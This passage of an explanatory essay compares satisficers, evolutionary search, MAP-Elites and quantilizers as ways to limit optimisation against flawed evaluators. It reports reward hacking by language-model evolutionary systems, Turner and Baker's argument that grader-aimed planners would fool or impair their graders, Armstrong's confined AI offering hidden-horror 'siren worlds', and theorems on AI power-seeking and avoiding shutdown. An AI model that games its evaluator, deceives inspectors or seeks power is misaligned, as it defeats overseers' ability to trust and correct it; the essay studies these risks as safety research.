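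Minimal-criterion methods instead use the threshold to decide which plans can have offspring. Scoring above it brings no further advantage. If the search in the bit-string example reaches 90 ones and then accepts any copy with at least 90, it will spend about 89% of its time at exactly 90. In the first illustration, the chance that all ten hidden bits are ones settles at about 34%. An ordinary search would continue to 100 ones, where harm is certain.

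This makes the criterion more robust than a stopping rule, because it works even if nobody stops the search. But it helps little in the second illustration, where the plans still contain about nine harmful bits on average.

*Quality-diversity* methods look for many good plans that differ from each other. According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), they were originally meant to overcome deception by keeping the population diverse in ways unrelated to its score. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the best-known of these methods.

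A user of MAP-Elites chooses some features of a plan and divides their possible values into cells. For the van, the features might be the time it reaches the clinic and the length of the driver's day. As *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2018) explains, the algorithm starts with random plans and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then picks plans at random from the occupied cells, mutates them and assigns the mutated plans to cells in the same way. Each cell holds only the highest-scoring plan found for it so far, as *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes.

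MAP-Elites is therefore a maximiser within each cell. Its advantage is that the user can compare the best plans from different cells. In the second illustration, suppose the cells group plans by how many of the ten harmful bits are ones. The best plan in the cell for zero is the harmless plan with exactly 90 ones, which an ordinary search has almost no chance of returning. With enough time, MAP-Elites would find and keep it, because plans with more ones belong in other cells.

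But choosing that feature requires knowing which bits are harmful. If the cells divided plans by the number of ones in their first half, the search would fill each cell with high-scoring plans that were mostly harmful. Diversity also doesn't repair a faulty evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, presents 26 new cases, including a MAP-Elites search that ended up exploiting its own evaluator.

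### Evolution driven by language models

In the past few years, researchers have begun to use large language models to produce the variations. The most prominent system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to discover algorithms. It keeps a population of programs, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it gives some of the better-scoring ones to a language model, which writes new programs based on them. An automated evaluator scores these, and the cycle repeats. A language model can rewrite a whole function sensibly, whereas most random changes to a program break it.

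*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that adds only correct, top-ranked programs to its database and keeps searching for better ones. AlphaEvolve can use MAP-Elites or separate subpopulations, called islands, to preserve variety.

For some problems there is little reason to stop sooner. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar system to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. If the evaluator checks the patterns correctly, the score is the true objective, so a higher score is always better.

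Evaluators for other tasks are easier to game, and a language model can produce more elaborate exploits than random mutation can. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that reward hacking was a frequent problem. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. In the study, a second AI agent looked for likely loopholes before the search began and caught many common ones, but others still emerged during the search.

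*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population, as in the tournament example. In its system, Vesper, a separate agent inspects the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent judges a candidate to be a hack, the system doesn't use it as a parent. This inspection seems more useful than a threshold for stopping exploits that appear early, because it can reject a plan whatever its score. But the inspecting agent is also an evaluator, and a long search may find hacks that it misses.

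Two planning systems from 2026 take opposite approaches to stopping. Murray and colleagues built GenePlan because earlier planners based on language models were satisficing and did not account for plan quality. GenePlan evolves Python programs, each meant to solve any task in a given family, and tries to minimise the number of actions in their plans. It runs for ten generations without stopping early, although in three of the eight families it reached the best possible average on its training tasks within one generation.

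On new tasks, GenePlan's average quality ratio was 0.91, where 1 means matching the best plan that any of the tested methods found. A leading conventional planner with a 30-minute limit scored 0.93, and prompting the same language model without evolution scored 0.64. Murray and colleagues also tested a version that gave every program the same score, so selection could not favour better programs. Its results average about 0.56, which suggests that the improvement came from selection and not just from asking the model repeatedly. They would like to add early stopping to save computation. They suggest, among other options, stopping when the scores level off, but a search that follows this rule could still go well past the point where a faulty score stops being useful.

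EvoPlan stops at the first valid plan. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, use a language model to propose and repair plans for robots, and a conventional program to check each plan against a formal description of the task. A valid plan scores 1. Any other well-formed plan scores

0.1 + 0.7 × *k*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of actions in the plan and *k* is the number that the robot could carry out before the first failure. The threshold is in the goal as well as the stopping rule, because all valid plans have the same score.

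In one block-stacking task, the first plan failed after three of its ten actions and scored 0.31. The second had 16 actions that all worked but didn't reach the goal, so it scored 0.80. The third failed after nine of 14 actions and scored 0.55. The fourth, with eight actions, was valid, and the search ended. After each failure, the language model received a report from the checker listing which action or goal condition to fix.

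Nukapotula and colleagues compared evolutionary search with a simple loop that repeatedly repairs a single plan, using block-stacking tasks in which the actions have misleading names. The loop reached this threshold more often, solving 88% of the tasks, while two versions of the evolutionary search solved 82% and 74%. On the tasks that both methods solved, however, the evolutionary search's plans had on average 1.25 more actions than the shortest possible plan, compared with 2.24 for the loop. The score gives no credit for a short valid plan, so the way a search generates plans can still affect which acceptable plan it finds when it stops at a threshold.

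A valid plan can still be dangerous, because the formal description leaves things out. Nukapotula and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches its destination after running a red light. When EvoPlan controls a robot, it also checks the route against limits learned from recordings of acceptable behaviour by cars on the road or by robots that people steered along pavements. One limit keeps the robot at least about 0.48 metres from the nearest obstacle or person. These limits can rule out harmful plans that a threshold on the plan's score would accept, because they apply to things the score omits. But they cover only the kinds of behaviour that the designers thought to measure, and they didn't prevent a collision in one of five simulated factory missions.

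Some goals have no exact checker. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2025) evolves different formal versions of a plain-language request and uses a trained neural network to assess whether the resulting plans do what the person asked. These plans followed the request more closely than those produced through translation by a language model alone. But the network can make the kinds of errors that an optimising search exploits, so a threshold is more useful here than with EvoPlan's exact checker.

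Many systems stop when they run out of budget, which limits optimisation unpredictably. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* tuned the instructions for a language model doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Dividing 64 trial runs equally among four parts of the instructions left too few runs per part to change any of them. Using only 32 runs, all on the self-correction part, raised the success rate from 64% to 76%.

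Evolution may also add less when the generator is already good. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analyses logs of earlier searches, which can involve tens of thousands of calls to a language model. It finds that independent samples from the model can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. The best of 10,000 independent samples typically represents about 13 bits of pressure relative to the model's own output, compared with 56 bits for the string with 90 ones.

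## What kinds of plan lie above the threshold

A threshold guarantees only that the plan a planner returns scores well enough, however it searches. Some plans that meet the threshold will be safe and others dangerous, so a satisficer's safety depends on which plans meet it and how likely its search is to return each one.

### How raising the threshold changes the mix

Suppose a town uses a planner to draw up its budget. The evaluator scores each proposal by how healthy the town's finances should look in five years. Most proposals are honest, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One proposal in a thousand is rigged. It scores 110 because it hides the town's debts where the evaluator doesn't check.

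The planner draws proposals at random and accepts the first one that reaches its threshold. The chance that this budget is rigged is

P(rigged | acceptable) = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*),

where *h* is the rigged share of all proposals, *a* is the chance that a rigged proposal reaches the threshold, and *b* is the chance that an honest one does. For a million proposals, the numbers work out as follows.

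| Threshold | Honest proposals that pass | Rigged proposals that pass | Chance that the accepted budget is rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 158,500 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 70 | 22,700 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 80 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 90 | 32 | 1,000 | 97% |

Raising the threshold removes honest budgets until almost all those left are rigged. A maximiser that examined all million proposals would almost certainly choose a rigged one.

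A higher threshold can also improve the mix of plans above it. If the rigged budgets were clumsy and averaged 40, with the same spread as the honest ones, a threshold of 60 would reduce the chance of accepting one to 0.014%, and a threshold of 80 would reduce it to 0.002%. The effect depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If raising the threshold excludes a larger share of the safe plans than of the dangerous ones, it makes the planner more dangerous.

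The search method matters as much as the threshold. An evolutionary algorithm might produce more rigged budgets if partly rigged ones also score well. If 1% of its proposals are rigged instead of 0.1%, the chance of accepting a rigged budget at a threshold of 70 rises from 4% to 31%, even with the same evaluator.

### Siren worlds

Armstrong warned in 2011 that satisficers might become maximisers, but made a case for thresholds in 2014. The argument works only if the worst plans are rare among all those that meet the threshold but common among the highest-scoring ones.

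He starts with a malicious superintelligent AI that people have confined. It can only design possible future worlds for people to inspect, and if they approve a design, it has to carry it out exactly. The AI can still do harm by offering a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides something hideous. The inspectors' checks are far simpler than a whole world, so a capable designer has many ways to hide suffering from them.

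The argument holds without the AI. If a siren world is possible, a search of every possible future for the one that best passes inspection will include it.

Armstrong argues that a siren world can outscore a genuinely good one, even though it needs both the horrors and the machinery to conceal them. He imagines a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after happy people whom it leaves free, and the other controls puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. An outside observer scores both populations on a scale that the two superintelligences know in advance. The puppets should score higher, because their controller can arrange every detail to suit the scale.

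Armstrong uses the term *marketing worlds* for worlds that rank highly because of this kind of tailoring. They may not hide anything terrible, but their high rank is no evidence that they are good. Extra checks don't solve this. If the inspectors look at a summary score, then run an automated test and then make a brief visit, an unlimited search will find worlds that score well, pass the test and impress the visitors.

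Armstrong expects a better mix lower down the ranking. Suppose people accept any world they would judge "pretty cool" and choose one of these at random. Siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific criteria, so he thinks ordinary acceptable worlds will far outnumber them. In the budget example, this is like setting the threshold at 60.

Random choice is one of several remedies Armstrong discusses. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world the search finds, which gives the same chances as random choice if worlds turn up in random order, and avoids having to list all the acceptable ones. Armstrong thought this better than his own idea of choosing the best of a small sample. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a siren, but also unlikely to be any good. He guessed that finding good worlds this way would take a sample of at least a trillion. If one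 world in a billion were a siren, a sample of a thousand would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one, while a sample of a trillion would contain about a thousand.

Armstrong also suggests searching only worlds that follow from a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 33,554,432 possible worlds. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, and because the decisions matter, at least one of the worlds is likely to be acceptable. But some of the decisions might be about which AI systems to switch on, and the proposal fails if one of those systems is itself optimising for the world that best passes inspection.

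### Designs that are nearly right

These remedies rely on dangerous worlds being rare among the acceptable ones, and a commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that they are. A world run by an AI whose designers got all but one of its values right might look as attractive as a siren world. There are probably more ways to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right, so such worlds could be common among the acceptable ones.

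A threshold can't help if flawed designs score as well as sound ones. If there are 99 flawed designs for every sound one, and both kinds are equally likely to reach any given score, then *a* equals *b* and 99% of the acceptable designs are flawed at every threshold. How much this matters depends on the flaw. A world with slightly too little music would still be pleasant to live in, but one where nobody could ever change their mind might not be.

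Another commenter on the post argued that the features people forget to specify may be correlated with the ones they do specify, so a world chosen for one good feature would tend to have others. This seems plausible for modest thresholds and ordinary plans, but it doesn't follow that a search over every possible world would pick one with the unspecified features.

Armstrong's remedies also depend on where the candidates come from. If the malicious AI supplies them, they could all be siren worlds, and choosing one at random or taking the first acceptable one would offer no protection. The remedies require a generator that doesn't optimise for passing inspection, or at least isn't very good at it.

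### Planners aimed at their evaluator

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that a common kind of planner can't meet that condition. In this design, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader might predict how many diamonds each plan will produce. But the actor is built only to get a high grade, so it searches for any plan the grader will score highly, including plans that fool the grader and produce no diamonds.

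They illustrate this with two mothers who each want their child to work hard and behave well. One gets her child to care about working hard and behaving well. The other gets her child to care about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. At first both children do their homework. But the second mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unconsciously rates a plan more highly if her child will spend time near him. As the child gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends less time on homework and more near the gym. If the child became superintelligent, he might find that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of ten million.

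The grader can be a calculation inside the planner, rather than a person or device that the planner can tamper with, and the planner will then search for inputs on which that calculation goes wrong. Improving the grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Turner and Baker imagine grading a plan by having enhanced humans study it for 5,000 years. A large enough set of plans would include one that impairs the humans' thinking and gets them to report a huge number. The same thing could happen even with a goal as simple as moving a strawberry, which suggests that the problem comes from aiming at the grade rather than from the difficulty of specifying the goal.

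The objection is to making a plan's score the main thing a powerful search tries to increase, not to all use of scores. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun faces little risk from the optimizer's curse, because he is comparing only a few plans and his errors in judging them are small.

Turner and Baker argue that even if a planner satisfices, a random plan above a high threshold for diamonds might still tend to involve building a dangerous superintelligence. Capping the grade at 1 would let some good plans get full marks, but they think many bad plans would too.

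They argue this by counting plans. Suppose a plan is a sequence of 100 actions, with ten possible actions at each step. Fooling the grader directly takes 60 particular actions, while writing and launching a program that will fool it takes only 40. Once the program is running, the other 60 actions can be anything, so 10<sup>60</sup> plans begin by launching the program, compared with 10<sup>40</sup> that begin by fooling the grader directly. If these are the only ways to reach the threshold, a planner that chooses at random among acceptable plans will almost always launch the program.

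The same calculation gives a different answer when the threshold is low. If the planner needs only one diamond and can order it from a jeweller in ten actions, 10<sup>90</sup> plans begin with those actions, 10<sup>30</sup> times as many as launch the program. Random choice among sequences of actions favours whatever meets the threshold in the fewest steps, so Turner and Baker's warning is strongest where ordinary plans don't meet the threshold. It also assumes that every sequence is equally likely, but most generators don't propose plans that way.

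### Why most outcomes need power

The dangers described so far come from flaws in the evaluator. Turner has argued that satisficers can also be dangerous for a different reason, which involves "power", his term for the ability to bring about many different outcomes. For example, a planner that stays switched on can usually bring about more outcomes than one that has shut down.

His satisficer has a set of options, each of which is an outcome or a gamble over outcomes. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the satisficer chooses at random, with equal chances, among the options whose expected utility is at least *t*. The probability that it chooses something from a set *X* is therefore

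(number of options in *X* worth at least *t*) / (number of all options worth at least *t*).

In Turner's example, a robot can go one way to get cherries, or the other way to get either apples or bananas. Suppose the three fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the robot in some order. The table compares, for each of the six possible orders, a maximiser with a satisficer that has a threshold of 3.

| Cherries, apples, bananas | Maximiser's choice | Satisficer's chance of choosing apples or bananas |
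|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Cherries | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | Cherries | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | Apples | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | Bananas | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | Apples | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | Bananas | 100% |

The maximiser chooses apples or bananas in four of the six cases. The satisficer is more likely to choose apples or bananas than cherries in two cases, and the chances are equal in the other four. Averaged over the six cases, both planners choose apples or bananas two-thirds of the time, as would a robot that picked fruit without regard to utility.

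This happens because the satisficer meets two conditions. First, the names of the options make no difference, so if cherries and apples swap utilities, they also swap their chances of selection. Second, adding options to a set never makes the satisficer less likely to choose from it. Each order of utilities that makes it favour cherries over the pair of apples and bananas therefore has two counterparts that make it favour the pair, one made by swapping the utilities of cherries and apples and the other by swapping those of cherries and bananas.

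Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing one of its inputs, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose the outcomes that require power include *n* separate copies of the outcomes that don't, where a copy is a set that matches the original once some outcomes trade places. Turner and Tadepalli prove that for every rearrangement of the utilities that makes a retargetable planner favour the outcomes that don't require power, at least *n* make it favour the ones that do.

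The result applies to any procedure that uses only the expected utilities of the options, including a maximiser, a satisficer and even a planner that always picks the worst option. It also applies to a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction of its options, if all the options are equally likely initially. Giving the harmful options a low initial probability can break the symmetry.

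Imitation doesn't meet the conditions. A robot that copies someone who always takes cherries will take cherries under all six orders, because its choice depends on which fruit the person took and not on the fruit's utility. Turner sees this as an advantage, since changing the utilities can't redirect an imitator towards strange and dangerous behaviour. But it also makes the imitator less useful. Turner points out that it's hard to get a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

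### Random actions and random outcomes

Turner argues that choosing actions at random is very different from choosing an outcome at random and then working out how to reach it, so a planner that acts at random need not end up powerful even if most outcomes require power. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who presses buttons at random soon gets eaten by a ghost. But most of the possible final states lie beyond the first level, so a player who picks one at random and plays skilfully towards it will usually have to survive that level. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

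Suppose a robot is in a locked room, and 99 of the 100 outcomes it could bring about require it to leave. The door opens with a six-digit code. If the robot presses six keys at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out. If it knows the code and chooses an outcome at random, it will leave 99% of the time.

A threshold can remove this protection. Suppose staying in the room scores 5, and some outcomes outside score 6 or more. With a threshold of 5, a satisficer that tries random sequences of actions will nearly always accept one that leaves it in the room. With a threshold of 6, every acceptable sequence opens the door. Finding one takes about a million attempts on average, or more if some outcomes outside score less than 6. But the satisficer will still leave the room, because it rejects every sequence that keeps it inside.

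Turner and Tadepalli apply their argument to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The player can end on far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying there. A planner that could reach any screen after 1,000 steps, and chose one at random, would therefore usually leave. DQN, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the room under any of the reward functions Turner and Tadepalli consider. Changing its rewards can't redirect it to outcomes it never discovers. Better algorithms can learn to reach more of the game, so changing their rewards can redirect them more easily.

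They speculate that the same will be true of systems in the real world. Current reinforcement-learning agents may be harmless because they can't learn the long sequences of actions needed to keep themselves running, but more capable ones may not have that limitation. They acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. The results also don't apply to systems that aren't retargetable, and needn't be worrying if the AI is aligned with human interests. They add that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues its reward, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals agents will have.

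### What "most utility functions" implies about real systems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises the step from these counts to predictions about AI. He focuses on an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) about agents that follow the best possible policy, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to later theorems. At least some should apply to the retargetability result, because it uses the same kind of count.

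One criticism concerns what "most" means. A claim about most utility functions could be about a particular agent, but that agent acts on its own utility function, so what it would do with rearranged utilities doesn't affect its behaviour. The claim could instead be that the designers might easily have built an agent with rearranged utilities. Thorstad thinks this needs a separate argument, because designers don't choose utilities by shuffling them.

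Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, supposes that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 would make a crime the best option. But it doesn't follow that he was lucky to have his actual values, or that adding more possible crimes would make him more likely to commit one.

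He also questions how one should count outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it might just count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most utility functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or sensible agents will treat all its states as much the same, in which case we can't predict much about what they will do by counting states.

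The first of these would work for Turner's satisficer. In the fruit example, suppose cherries are worth 10, apples 5 and bananas 0. With a threshold of 3, the robot chooses cherries half the time. If the designer offers ten identical crates of cherries and lists each as a separate option, the robot chooses cherries ten times out of eleven. But it's hard to see why a planner's safety should depend on how many times someone lists the same outcome. A planner that grouped equivalent outcomes before choosing would still choose cherries half the time.

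Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. An agent can want to keep its options open without being willing to cause a catastrophe, just as he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent can also seek power, in Turner's sense, to save whales or benefit people. To predict a disaster, one has to know something about what the agent values and how much it will sacrifice to get it.

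As evidence that AI systems may have more sensible values than the theorems assume, he describes asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This shows that it recognised the plan as wrong, but is weak evidence about which plans a capable agent would carry out after a long search.

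Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to seek power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He agrees that existing theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals or situations, and uses a more general model of decisions that favours no outcome in advance and allows any utility function. He concludes that the idea has some truth but may not be very useful for prediction, because there is often no way to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

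Tarsney thinks the idea becomes more predictive if an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense for the expected utility maximisers his argument assumes, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would never have to settle for less than its favourite. But a satisficer that can already reach an acceptable outcome doesn't have this reason to seek power. In Turner's model, it gains power only because it is equally likely to choose any acceptable outcome, and most of them require power. If it took the first acceptable outcome it found, and found the easy ones first, it might never seek power.

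Thorstad's old lady example also works differently for a satisficer. With a threshold of 0, helping her is the only acceptable option, and adding a thousand more crimes makes no difference if the evaluator scores them all correctly. But suppose the evaluator has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring each harmful option as acceptable, independently of the others. With three harmful options, a satisficer that chooses at random among the options scored as acceptable has a 1.5% chance of choosing a harmful one. With a thousand, an average of ten harmful options will be scored as acceptable, and the chance rises to 90%. Reducing the error rate to one in 100,000 would lower that to about 0.5%.

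The number of harmful options can therefore matter even if the planner's values are right and nobody has shuffled its utilities, because the evaluator makes mistakes and the satisficer is as likely to choose one acceptable option as another. A planner that seldom considered harmful options would be much less likely to choose one.

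## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a selection rule for planners whose generators rarely propose harmful plans. A planner that follows this rule is called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution that people trust and limits how much selection can raise any plan's probability.

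### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a proxy score and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the plans in the base distribution by proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked plans that together have a probability of *q*.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* at 0.01, the planner chooses from the top 1%. It could approximate this by drawing 10,000 plans and picking one at random from the best 100. If *q* is 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the planner becomes a maximiser restricted to plans that the base distribution could produce.

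MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. Suppose someone asks a planner to reduce deaths from cancer. Spreading another fatal disease would score well, because people would die of that first. But hardly anyone would do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

### The bound

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it has to multiply their probabilities by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. It discards all other plans. For every plan, therefore,

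*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If a random draw from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This bound holds for every non-negative harm function, so the designer doesn't have to measure the harm or even think of it.

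*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. But a quantilizer picks only from the top fraction *q* of plans, so *q* has to be much larger than the share of harmful plans. In the earlier budget example, one proposal in a thousand was rigged, and the rigged ones outscored all the others. A quantilizer would choose a rigged budget 1% of the time with *q* at 0.1, 10% of the time with *q* at 0.01, and every time with *q* at 0.001. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on LessWrong, calls the chance of an extreme action minuscule, which is true only if *q* is large enough.

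### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any selection rule that keeps the expected cost to at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function.

To see why, consider a cost that falls on a single plan. Under the limit, selection can make that plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. The cost could fall on any plan, so the same cap applies to all of them. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within these caps because it gives the top plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

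The random choice is essential. A designer might instead add a bonus for human-like plans to the score and take the plan with the highest total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this can lead to unlimited losses. The planner always takes the same plan, however rare it was in the base distribution, and that plan might be the one that causes all the harm.

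A designer who knows where the proxy's errors are can do better than the quantilizer. In the budget example, discarding the top 0.1% of proposals and choosing from the next 0.9% would remove every rigged budget. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, includes the reply that this can be optimal if the proxy gets worse quickly enough. But if the harm is elsewhere, cutting off the top lowers the score and weakens the bound, because each remaining plan becomes up to 111 times as likely, rather than up to 100 times.

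### A fixed fraction or a fixed score

A satisficer that draws plans from the base distribution until one is acceptable is also a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of acceptable plans. But its designer chooses the threshold score rather than *q*, which depends on how many plans reach that score.

Suppose a recession lowers the score of every honest budget by 20 points, while the rigged budgets still score 110. The table compares a threshold of 70 with a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

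| | Threshold of 70 | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rigged budget, normal year | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of a rigged budget, recession | 97% | 10% |
| Lowest score it accepts, normal year | 70 | About 74 |
| Lowest score it accepts, recession | 70 | About 54 |

In a normal year the threshold is safer, because more than 2% of proposals reach it and the satisficer selects less strongly than the quantilizer. In a recession, hardly any honest budget reaches 70, so the satisficer keeps drawing until it finds a rigged one, while the quantilizer accepts a weaker budget.

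A threshold can work as well as a fixed fraction if the designer knows how common good options are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that visits every state of its world, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold. Some states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is false. The threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupt states, so it is 0.9 if 1% of them are corrupt. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about a tenth of the states qualify. At most about one in ten of these is corrupt, and the rest have true rewards of at least 0.9, so the average true reward is at least about 0.81.

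Best-of-*n* has a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. It can only choose a plan it has drawn, and the chance that a given plan appears among *n* draws is at most *n* times its base probability. The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of the base distribution. The same bound applies to a satisficer that stops after *n* draws, so a limit on draws would have protected the town in the recession.

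For the same worst-case factor, the quantilizer gets slightly better scores than best-of-100. With *q* at 0.01, its choice averages the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution. Best-of-100 averages the 99th percentile and misses the top 1% about 37% of the time, but it needs only 100 draws and no estimate of where the top 1% begins.

A quantilizer gives up some capability in exchange for these guarantees. In the earlier example of 100-bit plans, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 typically returns a plan with 62 to 65 ones. Its chance of setting all ten hidden bits is about 0.8%, well below the 10% that the bound allows. To get 90 ones, it would need a *q* so small that the bound would be useless. The evolutionary search reaches such plans without drawing from the base distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

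### Where the base distribution comes from

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build, partly because it needs a base distribution that is safe and also contains useful plans.

Random actions are easy to generate but seldom useful, so a humanoid robot that sampled them to make coffee would need an extremely small *q*. With a uniform distribution over outcomes, the problem is instead that Turner and Tadepalli's result about power-seeking applies to the quantilizer.

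Human behaviour is a more promising source. Suppose people control the robot with a joystick and succeed in making coffee half the time. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.25 would choose from the best quarter of their attempts, and would nearly always succeed if successful attempts scored higher than failed ones.

But people can be too predictable for this to work. Suppose a very accurate model assigns 99.9% probability to a person's usual action and 0.1% to everything else. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer takes the usual action at least 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it may take an action the person would never take, which has a positive probability only because the model is slightly wrong.

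### Harms that the bound doesn't limit well

The bound is useful only if the base distribution's expected cost is small. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences, half of ordinary actions do a million units of good and the other half do a million units of harm, and the proxy measures neither. These effects cancel out on average, but the expected cost, which counts only the harm, is 500,000. With *q* at 0.01, the bound allows an expected cost of 50 million, which is more than the worst action can cause. The top 1% might all be harmful actions, in which case the quantilizer would be certain to do a million units of harm.

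Carey works out when quantilizing has the best guarantee. He treats true performance as the sum of the proxy score *U* and an unknown part that the proxy omits. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the omitted part lowers the demonstrators' true performance by at most *k* on average. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be.

| What the proxy omits | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
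|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, but no benefit | A quantilizer | Quantilizer's average *U*, minus *k*/*q* |
| Harm up to a limit *c*, and benefit of any size | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest *U* minus *c*, or demonstrators' average *U* minus *k* |
| Harm and benefit of any size | Imitating | Demonstrators' average *U* minus *k* |

If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer could lose 10 through what the proxy omits, while an imitator could lose only 1. Quantilizing therefore has the better guarantee only if it raises the average proxy score by more than 9. If plans can also have omitted benefits of up to 5 each, the quantilizer's possible loss rises to 55, because the benefits of some demonstrated plans can cancel out larger harms from others, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful plans.

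When the harm has a limit, a maximiser can lose at most *c*. A quantilizer might lose just as much, because all the omitted benefit could belong to plans it discards, so maximising would be better.

The last row seems the most realistic for a planner with wide influence, and in that row only imitation has a guarantee. The first row is more plausible for a narrow task such as planning a van's route, where the dispatcher's usual routes probably don't have large hidden benefits.

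### Many small choices

Quantilizing each choice in a series separately can remove the protection. Suppose the town has ten departments, each with a planner who drafts its budget. One in ten of the drafts a planner might write relies on heavy borrowing, and those drafts make the department's finances look best. The town can survive if nine departments borrow heavily, but it goes bankrupt if all ten do.

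With independent random drafts, the chance of bankruptcy is one in ten billion. If each department instead uses a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, every department borrows and bankruptcy is certain, so the ten choices together multiply the risk by 10<sup>10</sup>. A single quantilizer that ranked complete sets of ten budgets, also with *q* = 0.1, would keep the risk below one in a billion.

Costs that simply add up are less of a problem. If each department that borrowed cost the town a fixed sum, separate quantilizers would raise the expected total at most tenfold. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of choices, and designers can't easily rule those out.

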